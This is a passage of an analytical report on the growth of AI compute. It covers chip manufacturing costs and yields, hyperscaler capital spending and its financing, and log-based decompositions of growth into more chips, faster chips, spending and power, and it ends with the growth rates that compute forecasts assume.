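The next shortage may be of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which TSMC uses to print the finest patterns and only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to a SemiWiki forum thread, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, suggested in a March 2026 interview that they were becoming the next bottleneck. In July, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, since it orders tools well in advance. By October it said equipment supply was tight, though it kept its capital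 budget for the year at $60–64 billion. Memory makers need the same machines, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's.

### How volume can lower the cost of a chip

A chip factory costs almost as much to run half empty as full, because most of the expense is the building and machines. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $4 billion a year and spends another $5,000 on materials and labour for each wafer. Each wafer then costs $25,000 if the factory makes 200,000 a year, and $15,000 if it makes 400,000.

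This saving ends when the factory is full, as TSMC's 3 nm lines already are. Chiam and colleagues expected them to run above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. Further growth needs another factory with its own fixed costs, and some of the new sites are expensive. TSMC expects its overseas factories to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. Chip designers also have fixed costs, mainly for design and software, which matter most to companies that commission custom chips.

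Factories also get better with practice. When a process is new, many dies have defects, and engineers raise the yield (the share of dies that work) by finding and fixing the causes one at a time. On a $17,500 wafer with 60 dies, each good die costs $583 at a 50% yield and $365 at 80%, a saving of 37%. But logic dies are only about 13% of the cost of an AI chip's components, so the whole chip gets about 5% cheaper.

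Packaging yields matter more, since a failed package wastes the memory and dies already attached. If the parts and packaging cost $6,000 per attempt, each working chip costs $6,670 when 90% of attempts succeed and $6,120 when 98% do. Nvidia had trouble with this step on Blackwell, which needed the newer form of CoWoS, until it changed a mask in late 2024. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports yields of at least 98% on packages with a silicon base 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, so there is little left to gain from improving yields.

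Wright's law describes the combined effect of such improvements. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, found in 1936 that the cost of an aircraft fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. As a formula:

new cost = old cost × (1 − L)^D

where L is the learning rate and D is the number of doublings in cumulative output. Take a chip that costs $1,000 after the first 100,000 units, with a learning rate of 20%. By 800,000 units output has doubled three times, and the cost is $1,000 × 0.8³ = $512. Reaching the next 20% takes another 800,000 units, so the savings come quickly in a young industry and slowly in a mature one.

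### Did AI chips get cheaper to make?

Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $22.0 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52.1 billion in 2025. The estimates cover logic, HBM, packaging and smaller parts such as circuit boards. They exclude servers, networking and buildings (Epoch AI, *FAQ*).

The cost per unit of compute is the spending divided by the compute added. Epoch estimates sales of about 0.93 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024, 1.4 million in the third, and 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025. If sales grew at a steady rate in the other quarters, the total would be about 5.3 million for 2024 and between 13 and 14.5 million for 2025, depending on how strong the last quarter was.

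Component cost per H100-equivalent therefore fell 5–14%, from about $4,150 in 2024 to $3,600–3,950 in 2025. The 2025 spending includes about $2.5 billion for 700,000 H200s that Nvidia had built but not sold. Excluding them, the cost fell 9–18%.

Dividing the same 13–14.5 million H100-equivalents by about 400,000 advanced wafers gives 33–36 per wafer. This is lower than the 41 calculated for the H100 and the 49 for the B300, as expected, because the wafers also include weaker chips such as the H20 and Trainium2 and some silicon not yet sold. Most of the year's growth in compute came from using more silicon. Compute rose about 2.5×, or a little more, while the four designers' use of advanced wafers rose about 2.2×.

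The stock of AI compute, a fair measure of cumulative output, grew 3.3× in the year to the third quarter of 2025, or about 1.7 doublings. At a learning rate of 20% per doubling, the cost would have fallen 32%. It actually fell 5–18%, which implies a learning rate of only 3–11%. Even that probably overstates the effect of volume, because part of the fall came from better or differently balanced chips.

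The B200 costs 26% less to make per H100-equivalent than the H200, but much of that apparent saving comes from including less memory, the most expensive component. The H200 costs about $3,480 and counts as one H100-equivalent, while the B200 costs about $6,400 and counts as 2.5, or $2,560 each. The H200 has 141 GB of memory per H100-equivalent, and the B200 has only 77 GB. The B300 has 115 GB, which offsets part of the saving.

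Breaking the total into components shows where the cost fell. The last column assumes that compute grew 2.5× between the two years.

| Component | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 | Growth | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 2.6× | up 4% |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 2.3× | down 10% |
| Packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 2.1× | down 17% |
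| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 1.9× | down 24% |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | 2.4× | down 5% |

Packaging and the smaller parts probably got cheaper per unit of compute because each package now holds more compute. A B300 is two and a half times as fast as an H100 but still needs only one circuit board. The packaging itself did not get cheaper, as Epoch's price for a wafer's worth of CoWoS is $17,000 for the newer kind and $12,000 for the older.

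The cost of memory stayed the same, and its share of the total rose. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up 52% of component spending in the first quarter of 2024 and 63% in the last quarter of 2025. The rise is probably real, but the possible ranges for the two shares overlap. If every component's cost lies at the unfavourable end of its range, the share could have been 42% to 62% at the start and 54% to 73% at the end.

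This is a weak test of learning in the factories, because Epoch doesn't observe what they spend. It applies a fixed price to 3 nm wafers, so its estimates wouldn't reflect a fall in TSMC's costs or prices during 2025. They reflect changes in the number of chips, their design and their memory far better than changes in manufacturing costs.

### Who keeps the savings

TSMC's production costs appear to have fallen relative to its prices. Its gross margin rose from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) to 66.4% in the same quarter of 2026, even though its new 2 nm process was holding the margin down. Customers paid $2.98 for every dollar TSMC spent on production, up about 21% from $2.47 a year earlier.

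The margin covers all of TSMC's products, and it probably rose in 2026 both because costs fell and because prices went up. TSMC credited cost improvements and fuller factories for the second-quarter rise, and TechNode reported in June that 3 nm prices were set to go up 15% in the second half of the year. Whatever the mix of causes, TSMC kept the gain from higher volume. If the market had spare capacity, competitors would have forced the company to pass some of that gain on to customers.

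Memory prices affect the cost of an AI chip more than wafer prices do. If logic is 13% of the component cost, a 15% rise in wafer prices makes the chip about 2% more expensive. The same rise in HBM prices, at 63% of the cost, would add more than 9%, enough to cancel most of the fall from 2024 to 2025. Chiam and colleagues expect upward pressure on HBM prices when customers negotiate them for 2027, because memory makers will want more money before they switch any wafers from ordinary memory to HBM.

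## How much of the growth comes from spending more?

The largest buyers of compute have quadrupled their spending on data centres and equipment in about three years, but in 2026 part of the increase went to higher prices rather than more compute.

### From bigger training runs to bigger budgets

"AI and Compute", a 2018 OpenAI analysis, measured how much arithmetic developers used to train the largest AI models. The amount rose 300,000-fold, or about tenfold a year, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. OpenAI credited part of the rise to GPUs and TPUs, which did more operations per dollar. It attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

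Better chips can't have supplied much of a tenfold annual gain in compute per training run. If compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it rises 1.32× a year, so spending per run has to rise about 7.6× a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 million today would cost about $58 million in two years and about $190 billion in six.

Growth that fast had to slow, but CSET's *AI and Compute*, a report from a Georgetown University think tank, found the trend roughly intact as far as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In a larger sample of systems, growth looks slower, with compute doubling about every six months between 2012 and mid-2021, or nearly quadrupling each year.

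In 2018 a lab could make a training run ten times larger by gathering chips that already existed, because one run used a tiny part of the world's supply. The leading AI companies now use so much compute that they mostly need newly made chips, and how many they can get depends on what they and their cloud providers can spend each year.

### What the largest buyers spend

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on assets that last for years, such as buildings and servers. Four companies make up most of the total for AI, and all four gave updates on their 2026 plans in October. Amazon still expects to spend $220 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), up from the $200 billion it announced in February. Meta (2026) narrowed its range to $135–145 billion. Microsoft lowered its forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion (CNA, 2026,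 *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years*). Alphabet kept the plan it set in July, which SiliconANGLE reported as $195–205 billion.

The table sets those plans beside the companies' accounts for earlier calendar years.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78 billion | $128 billion | $77.3 billion | about $220 billion |
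| Alphabet | $53 billion | $91 billion | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $76 billion | $118 billion | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $246 billion | $409 billion | $208.8 billion | $720–740 billion |

Spending rose 1.66× in 2025 and will rise about 1.78× in 2026 if the companies meet the middle of their plans. To meet its plan, Alphabet would need to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, at least a fifth more than in the third, as Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

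The totals are approximate because the companies count spending differently. Microsoft records the full value of a leased data centre in the quarter the lease begins, while Meta counts principal repayments. Amazon's figure includes spending on robots and satellites.

Oracle, a smaller cloud company, spent $55.7 billion in its fiscal year to May 2026. Oracle (2026) expects capital spending to peak in its fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and to fall in 2029. It also expects some customers to supply their own hardware, which will appear in those customers' accounts.

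Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' capex at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, four times its level when GPT-4 was released in March 2023, or growth of about 59% a year. On Epoch's trend, capex would reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The four companies' plans plus Oracle's latest annual figure add up to slightly more than Epoch's 2026 figure. Alphabet has said its capex will increase significantly in 2027, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects Amazon's to be "meaningfully more" that year.

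### How much of a dollar of capex reaches a chip factory

Only part of this money buys AI chips. On its April earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that about two thirds of its quarterly capex went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. The other third went on long-lived assets, mainly data-centre sites and buildings, which Microsoft expects to earn money for 15 years or more. The split was the same in the June quarter. Capex includes the equipment that delivers power inside a data centre, but not electricity bills, which are a running cost.

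At Microsoft, AI chips account for at most two thirds of capex, since that figure also includes ordinary servers. Amazon's share can be roughly estimated from Jassy's statement to investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or 2.25 million a year. If all of them were Nvidia B300s at $43,000 each, they would cost $97 billion, or 44% of Amazon's planned capex. Many are Amazon's own Trainium chips, which are far cheaper, so the true share must be lower unless the rate has risen a lot since he spoke.

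Much of the money spent on chips goes to the supplier's margin. Only about 21 cents of each dollar spent on B200s pays for production, so if a company spent two thirds of its capex on B200s, about 14 cents of each capex dollar would reach the firms that make the silicon, memory and package. If it bought Google's TPU v7 instead, the figure would be about 28 cents.

Industry totals also support this. Epoch AI estimates that $52 billion of components went into the four main designers' chips in 2025. That equals 13% of the four companies' capex that year, and some of those chips went to other buyers.

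A constant margin doesn't slow the growth of compute. If Nvidia's gross margin is 75% in both years, doubling spending still doubles the number of chips bought. The effect of a change in margin depends on its cause. If the margin fell to 71.5% because Nvidia cut prices, each dollar would buy 14% more chips, but if it fell because memory became more expensive, each dollar would buy no more chips than before.

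### Price increases inside the totals

Some of the increase in spending in 2026 went to higher prices rather than more equipment. In April, Microsoft said it planned to spend roughly $190 billion in the calendar year, including about $25 billion due to higher component prices. Without those price increases, the same purchases would have cost about $165 billion. Planned spending was 1.61× the 2025 level in dollars, but only 1.40× at constant prices.

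The effect of higher prices was sharper over a single quarter. Microsoft (2026) reported in July that its capex rose from $31.9 billion in the March quarter to $41 billion in the June quarter. It had forecast that higher component prices would add about $5 billion, which is more than half of the actual $9.1 billion increase.

Amazon's July increase in this year's spending, from $200 billion to $220 billion, may also have been largely due to higher prices. Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* (2026) attributes the increase to constraints on the supply of memory chips. If higher prices account for the whole $20 billion, Amazon's real spending growth this year is 1.56× instead of 1.72×. Meta's October results give no figure for prices.

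If all four companies faced price rises like Amazon's or Microsoft's, this year's growth would be between 1.55× and 1.62× instead of 1.78×. This range is extrapolated from two companies, and Microsoft's figure also covers components for ordinary servers, whose prices may have risen by a different amount from those of AI chips.

A more expensive chip can still lower the cost of computing. A B300 costs more than an H100, but by Epoch's figures an H100's worth of computing costs about $17,200 on the B300 and $25,000 on the H100 itself. In contrast, the $25 billion at Microsoft is the extra cost of buying the same parts.

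### Where the money comes from

Until recently the largest companies paid for nearly all their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, but most no longer can. The table uses the latest period for which both figures are available.

| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Cash spent on capex | Capex as a share of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
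| Microsoft | April to June 2026 | $55.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 65% |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | 106% |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | 121% |
| Amazon | year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | 125% |
| Oracle | year to May 2026 | $32.0 billion | $55.7 billion | 174% |

The change has been quick. Amazon's share was 89% a year earlier, based on the cash-flow figures in Amazon (2026). The second quarter of 2026 was Alphabet's first with negative free cash flow (operating cash flow less capex) in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Microsoft is the exception, though its share would be 74% if it included the data centres it leases.

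These companies fill the gap with savings, borrowing and new shares. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter. Together these raised over four times its cash shortfall for the quarter, so it was probably also raising money for later quarters. Meta still holds $82.5 billion in cash and securities. It plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027 and lists raising capital among the reasons.

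Oracle relies on outside money the most. It owed $125 billion at the end of August, nearly twice its annual revenue. In late October it promised to raise no more than another $20 billion through fiscal 2030, and five days later it raised the full amount. IBTimes UK's *Oracle Stock Under Pressure From Existing $125B Debt* reports that the new bonds carry interest rates of 7% to 8.65% and that the new shares were discounted by 11.2%. Some of the bonds mature in 2046, long after any chips bought with the money will have stopped being worth running.

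A weak borrower can still raise money, but at a higher cost. The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity* reports that orders for $10 billion of Oracle's bonds peaked at $38 billion, although the ratings agency S&P had cut the company to one step above junk in July.

OpenAI and Anthropic also spend heavily on compute, but they mostly rent it. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle use those payments to buy chips, so adding the labs' spending to the cloud companies' capex would count much of the same compute twice. Anthropic's five-year lease of TPU systems alone averages $32 billion a year, close to Meta's capex for a single quarter.

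The cloud companies depend on these customers to different degrees. Oracle relies heavily on OpenAI, which loses money, according to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*. Microsoft says nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than the frontier labs. But its contracted future revenue rose 84% that year, or 25% excluding OpenAI. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft would lose a much larger share of its expected growth than of its current revenue.

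### Can revenue pay for it?

The first argument for the spending is that cloud sales are growing faster as the companies build more. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue rose 39% at Amazon's AWS and 48% at Microsoft's Azure, and more than doubled at Google Cloud. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy projects that AWS will grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would raise its annual revenue from $184 billion now to about $360 billion.

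Customers would buy more computing power if more were available. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, according to ANI's *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% To USD 92.3 Bn* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year while the world's capacity to produce them grows three- to fourfold, though it warns that the two are hard to compare. Demand at today's prices is also a weak guide to what customers would pay if AI companies stopped selling at a loss.

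AWS is profitable, which is better evidence than sales alone. Its operating income rose from $11.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.8 billion a year later, an annualized gain of $25.6 billion. That is a 22% return on the $116 billion Amazon spent on capex in the year to September 2025, or 12% on the $211 billion it spent the following year.

Neither number is exact, because some of Amazon's capex went on warehouses and some of the extra profit came from services that have little to do with AI. Amazon also doesn't charge depreciation on a data centre until it opens, so its profits look higher while much of the new capacity is under construction. Still, a return in that range would cover the cost of borrowing for a company with Amazon's credit.

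Spending may not keep growing this fast, mainly because capex is rising much faster than operating cash flow. Amazon's capex grew 82% in the year to September, while its operating cash flow grew 29%. If both grew at those rates for another year, the amount by which capex exceeds operating cash flow would rise from $42 billion to about $166 billion. To hold that shortfall at $42 billion with the same growth in cash flow, Amazon could raise capex by only 23%.

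Investors have begun to react to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell 12% the day after its results, their largest one-day fall ever. The cost of insuring Meta's debt against default has reached a record, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. S&P lowered its outlook on Meta in October because Meta has fewer ways than its rivals to earn money from AI. Those rivals can rent out spare chips through large cloud businesses, whereas Meta has to earn most of its return through advertising.

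The arguments are partly about different things, because revenue may well justify the existing data centres even if spending is growing too fast to continue. Once a company invests all its operating cash flow, its capex can grow only as fast as that cash flow unless it borrows more each year. For these companies, that limit is roughly 1.3× a year, compared with capex growth of 1.78× in 2026. Epoch projects capex of a little over $1 trillion in 2027, which would already slow growth to about 1.3×.

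### When more money buys few extra chips

Higher spending also adds less compute when factories are full, as they were for much of 2026. Microsoft's April plan was to spend $72 billion more than in 2025, but $25 billion of that would cover higher prices. By this rough measure, about 65 cents of each additional dollar would buy more equipment.

Companies can't always spend as much as they plan. Microsoft planned capex of $50 billion for the September quarter but spent $45.2 billion, because capacity it had ordered from other companies arrived late. In April, Microsoft's CFO, Amy Hood, expected the company to remain short of capacity at least through 2026, despite the larger budget.

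A single company can still get more compute by outbidding the others. Suppose factories can make 100 chips, and two companies spend $50 each to buy 50 apiece. If the first doubles its budget, the two spend $150 on the same 100 chips, and the price rises from $1 to $1.50. The second company then gets 33 chips, and the first gets 67, which is a third more than before for twice the money.

Higher prices give suppliers a reason to expand, but suppliers decide how much of the extra revenue to invest. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is less than a tenth of what its four largest indirect customers plan to spend. Because new factories take years to build, an increase in customers' budgets in 2026 mostly affects output from 2028 onward, and only if suppliers expect the demand to last that long.

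## How much does each source contribute when they are combined?

Since 2019, about half of the growth in compute at the largest AI supercomputers has come from more chips and half from faster chips. Split another way, about 70% came from higher spending and 30% from cheaper computation. Both splits describe the same growth, so a share from one can't be added to a share from the other.

### Turning a product into shares

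If the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grow 1.6×, compute grows 2.56×, a gain of 1.56 times the original amount. An analyst who counts the extra chips first credits them with 0.6 of that 1.56, or 38%, and credits speed with the other 62%. An analyst who counts speed first gets the opposite split, even though both factors grew equally.

As with Dally's factors, comparing logarithms avoids this problem:

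share = log(growth of the factor) / log(growth of the total)

In the example, each share is log 1.6 / log 2.56, or 50%. Shares can also be calculated from doubling times, without logarithms. If compute doubles every 9 months and computation per dollar doubles every 30 months, computation per dollar supplies 9/30, or 30%, of the growth. If one factor shrinks, its share is negative and the other factor's share is more than 100%.

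### More chips or faster chips

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025) collected data on about 500 systems built between 2019 and early 2025, and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. The compute of these systems, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, grew 2.5× a year. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6× a year, so each supplied half of the growth. The 90% interval for growth in the number of chips is 1.45× to 1.78× a year, so its share could be between 40% and 62%.

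The split also depends on the number format and on who owns the systems. "Fastest format" below means each chip's highest speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits.

| Systems | Format | Chips, growth a year | Speed per chip, growth a year | Share from more chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16-bit | 1.60× | 1.60× | 50% |
| All | Fastest | 1.46× | 1.77× | 40% |
| Companies | 16-bit | 1.82× | 1.50× | 60% |
| Companies | 8-bit, from mid-2021 | 2.14× | 1.48× | 66% |
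| Governments and universities | Fastest | 1.11× | 1.75× | 16% |

Companies bought many more chips each year. Governments and universities mostly replaced old chips with newer ones, and the interval for their growth in chip numbers includes zero. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and less than 4% of Google's TPUs, so the trends mainly describe buyers of Nvidia chips.

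In a more recent example, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65% in units and doubled in compute between the second and third quarters of 2026. More units supplied log 1.65 / log 2, or 72%, of the growth, and faster chips supplied the other 28%. Both inputs are rounded. If units rose 60–70% and compute grew 1.9–2.1×, the share from units could be between 63% and 83%.

The average chip in that quarter counted as 2.5 H100s, slightly more than a TPU v7, so the shipments probably included a newer model. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began shipping Google's TPU 8i in its fiscal third quarter, though that quarter may not match Epoch's exactly. The 28% is based only on peak 8-bit speed, and Epoch AI considers this conversion most accurate for training.

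### Dollars and computation per dollar

The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Computation per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, or 1.32× a year. Spending on chips must therefore have grown about 1.9× a year (2.5 / 1.32), which accounts for 70% of the growth.

Pilz and colleagues found nearly the same for the leading supercomputers. Inflation-adjusted hardware cost grew 1.92× a year and computation per dollar grew 1.36×. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trend largely repeats Epoch's chip prices. Where an owner had not published a cost, they multiplied the number of chips by a price from Epoch's database and then by fixed allowances for servers (1.64), networking (1.23) and bulk discounts (0.85). These allowances do not affect the growth rate because they are the same every year. If networking has become a larger share of the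 cost, true spending has grown faster than this estimate.

Comparing two individual systems can also mislead. Summit, a US government machine, led the field in 2019, and xAI's Colossus led in March 2025. Colossus has 57 times Summit's 16-bit speed and 7.2 times as many chips, so more chips supplied 49% of the gain, close to the trend. But Colossus cost $7 billion, 35 times as much as Summit's $200 million, so measured by cost, spending's share is 88%. Part of the difference comes from the discount that national laboratories get. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that companies have paid 1.5 to 2 times as much for chips as US national laboratories. If Summit had cost that much more, spending's share would fall to 71–78%.

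World sales give a lower figure for spending's share of the growth. In Epoch AI's January sales table, total spending on AI chips rose 1.77× between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, from $28.9 billion to $51.2 billion. Compute rose 2.86×, so computation per dollar improved 1.62× and spending supplied 54% of the growth. The improvement in computation per dollar was unusually large because Nvidia's customers moved from the H100 generation to Blackwell during that year. Blackwell's B200 counts as 2.5 H100s and costs $37,000 in the table, against $25,000 for the H100, so it provides 1.7× the computation per dollar. Nvidia first sold the B200 about two and a quarter years after the H100, so the gain averages 1.27× a year, slightly below the long-run trend.

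### What makes each chip faster

The speed of AI chips has grown roughly 1.6× a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. At a fixed 16-bit format, growth is 1.36× a year. The ratio of the two, 1.18× a year, looks like the gain from shorter number formats.

Matrix units and shorter formats together probably contribute more than 1.18× a year. Epoch AI doesn't state which format its 1.6× a year uses, but other figures suggest that it counts each chip at its best, with matrix units included. Epoch credits matrix units and shorter formats with about half of the improvement since they appeared. Speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic grew 1.28× a year, by the estimate that Pilz and colleagues quote, which is about half of 1.6× on a logarithmic scale. That leaves 1.25× a year for matrix units and formats combined. The 1.18× is smaller because 16-bit numbers already include one of the halvings in length,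 and because Epoch's 16-bit series includes some matrix-unit speeds.

The supercomputer data give a better estimate of the contribution from number formats, because the leading systems of 2019 already had matrix units. Speed per chip grew 1.77× a year at each chip's fastest format and 1.60× at 16 bits, and dividing the two gives about 1.11× a year from formats. The same division for company systems gives 1.10×. Both figures fit the hardware change between 2019 and 2025, when the fastest format for AI went from 16 bits to 8. That doubled speed once, which is equivalent to 1.12× a year over six years.

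Chips have also become faster by using more silicon and more electricity. Nvidia raised 16-bit matrix speed 7.1× between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024. The A100 has one die of a little over 800 mm² and the B200 has two of about that size, so the extra silicon accounted for about 35% of the gain. Between the H100 and the B200, the second die accounted for 87% of the gain, and speed per die rose only 11%.

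Power rose more than silicon. Epoch's sales table lists 400 watts for the A100 and 1,200 for the B200. That threefold rise corresponds to 56% of the gain in speed. According to Epoch's overview of AI chips, the B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, which implies a smaller rise in power and a share of about 44%. These shares overlap with the 35% for silicon because much of the extra power goes to the second die.

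### The H100's seventeenfold gain per dollar

Epoch's claim that the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100 rests on prices of $34,000 and $5,700, a ratio of 6. The chip must therefore be about 100 times as fast. The speeds that Epoch AI lists for the P100 and the H100's datasheet speeds give that ratio only when the two chips use different formats:

| P100 format | H100 format | Speed, H100 against P100 | Computation per dollar |
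|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP32, general circuits | 7.2× | 1.2× |
| FP16 | FP16, matrix units | 52× | 8.7× |
| FP16 | FP8, matrix units | 104× | 17× |
| FP32 | FP16, matrix units | 106× | 18× |
| FP32 | FP8, matrix units | 213× | 36× |

The third row matches Epoch's figure, and the fourth comes close. In both rows, the H100 uses numbers with half as many bits as the P100 does. When both chips use 16-bit numbers, the gain is 8–9×, depending on the P100 version. That is about 1.4× a year, still above the long-run trend of 1.32×.

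The seventeenfold gain is a fair figure for a developer who moved from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers along with the new chip, but a scientist who stayed with 32-bit arithmetic on the general circuits gained almost nothing per dollar in six years. These gains also depend on the H100's price. At the $25,000 that Epoch uses in its sales database, the H100's advantage at 16 bits would be about 12×, and the seventeenfold gain would be nearly 24×.

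### Why the shares change with the period

Chip designers release new generations every year or two, so over a short period each source's share of the growth depends mostly on where the period falls in that cycle. The next table uses Epoch's estimates of Nvidia's sales between third quarters of different years.

| Period | Chips sold | Average speed per chip | Compute sold | Share from more chips |
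|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 2.67× | 0.91× | 2.43× | 110% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 0.97× | 2.94× | 2.85× | −3% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 2.58× | 2.68× | 6.93× | 49% |

In the first year, Nvidia sold many more H100s, along with the weaker H20 for China, so the average chip became slower. In the second year, it sold slightly fewer chips, but most of them were the faster Blackwells. Over both years together, the number of chips and the performance per chip contributed about equally to growth, though neither year alone is a good guide to the long run.

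The share of the gain credited to matrix units depends just as much on the starting date. Nvidia's P100 had no matrix units. From the P100 to the H100 at 8 bits, they account for about 43% of the gain in speed, the general circuits for 42% and the move from 16 to 8 bits for 15%. The V100, released a year after the P100, already had matrix units. If the comparison starts with the V100, the introduction of matrix units contributes nothing, and the move to 8 bits accounts for 25% of the gain.

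Spending probably contributed a larger share of growth during the rush that followed ChatGPT's release. New compute grew roughly 6× in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If computation per dollar improved at its usual 1.32×, spending grew about 4.5× and accounted for 85% of the growth.

### Why they change with the unit

A "chip" is a poor unit when one package can hold two dies. Nvidia's compute sales grew 2.85× between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, and the part that came from "more hardware" depends on how an analyst counts hardware:

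| Unit | Growth in the year | Share of the growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.97× | −3% |
| Dollars | 1.71× | 51% |
| Dies | 1.80× | 56% |
| Rated power | 1.91× | 62% |

All the growth came from better products if we count chips, but more than half came from more silicon if we count dies. The die count is closer to what TSMC had to manufacture.

Splitting growth by power gives more consistent results than splitting it by chips. Epoch AI reports that the record for the computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the power record. More power therefore supplied 70% of the growth. Pilz and colleagues found power growing 1.95× a year and energy efficiency 1.34×, which also gives power a 70% share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and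 2025 while its compute grew around 4× a year, which puts power's share at 79%.

The compute used to train the largest individual models has grown about 4.2× a year. Pilz and colleagues found that the fastest company supercomputers grew 3.0× a year and that training runs became 1.4× longer each year, which multiply to 4.2×. Longer runs account for 23% of that growth and require no additional hardware.

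### What the order still changes

When two factors act separately, each one's share of the gain, measured in logarithms, is the same whichever is counted first. The order still matters when one change makes another possible. Smaller transistors made room for matrix units, which is one reason the share of Nvidia's thousandfold gain credited to smaller transistors is 13% by Dally's account and 41% by a count of published speeds.

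Spending and chip speed are similarly connected, because buyers pay more for faster chips. An analyst can therefore credit part of the B200's speed either to Nvidia's engineering or to customers paying almost 50% more.

### The estimates together

The table below applies to a year in which compute grows about 2.5×. Within each account, the two main factors multiply to roughly the total. The rows marked "part of" are included in speed per chip and overlap. The last column gives the spread across the cases above, excluding Nvidia's single years and the Summit-Colossus comparison.

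| Account | Source of growth | Growth a year | Share of growth | Range across cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | More chips | 1.6× | about 50% | 16–72% |
| Production | More speed per chip | 1.6× | about 50% | 28–84% |
| Part of speed per chip | Shorter number formats | 1.10–1.18× | 10–18% | |
| Part of speed per chip | Speed at a fixed format | 1.36–1.6× | 34–51% | |
| Part of speed per chip | Smaller transistors | 1.06–1.36× | 6–34% | |
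| Spending | More dollars | 1.9× | about 70% | 54–85% |
| Spending | More computation per dollar | 1.32–1.36× | about 30% | 15–46% |
| Power | More electricity | 2.0× | about 70% | 70–79% |
| Power | More computation per watt | 1.34× | about 30% | 21–30% |

The range for smaller transistors is wide because the lower end counts only the recent gain in density, 5–6% a year, while the upper end attributes the whole 1.36× trend at 16 bits to smaller transistors, even though larger dies and higher power also contributed.

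Custom chips do not have a separate row. At the prices in Epoch's sales table, Google's TPU v7 costs about $11,700 and is about 92% as fast as the B200, which costs about $37,000. Choosing the TPU over the B200 therefore gives a buyer a one-time gain of about 2.9× in computation per dollar. How much this adds each year depends on how quickly custom chips gain market share, and the estimates of TPU prices are too rough to separate that effect from the general trend.

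## What do forecasts assume about each source?

Forecasters start from the current stock of AI compute and pick a growth rate for each factor in the production identity or the spending identity. They multiply the rates to get the next year's additions, add those to the stock, and repeat this for each later year. Since 2020, forecasters have mostly agreed on how fast chips improve, and they have been about right. They have disagreed about spending and production, and have usually underestimated both.

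### Chips: four forecasts, nearly one rate

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast when someone could afford to train a human-level AI. Cotra assumed that computation per dollar would double about every 2.5 years. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, starts with hardware efficiency growing 27.5% a year, compounded continuously. At that rate, efficiency grows 1.32× in a year and also doubles about every 2.5 years.

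In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) expected hardware to improve by no more than about 100× in 15 years, or at most 1.36× a year, mostly through chip design. Romeo Dean used 1.35× a year in the compute forecast for AI 2027. All four forecasts are close to the measured trends in computation per dollar, which are 1.32× and 1.36× a year. But the forecasts are not independent, because Dean extrapolated Epoch's trend and Epoch built GATE.

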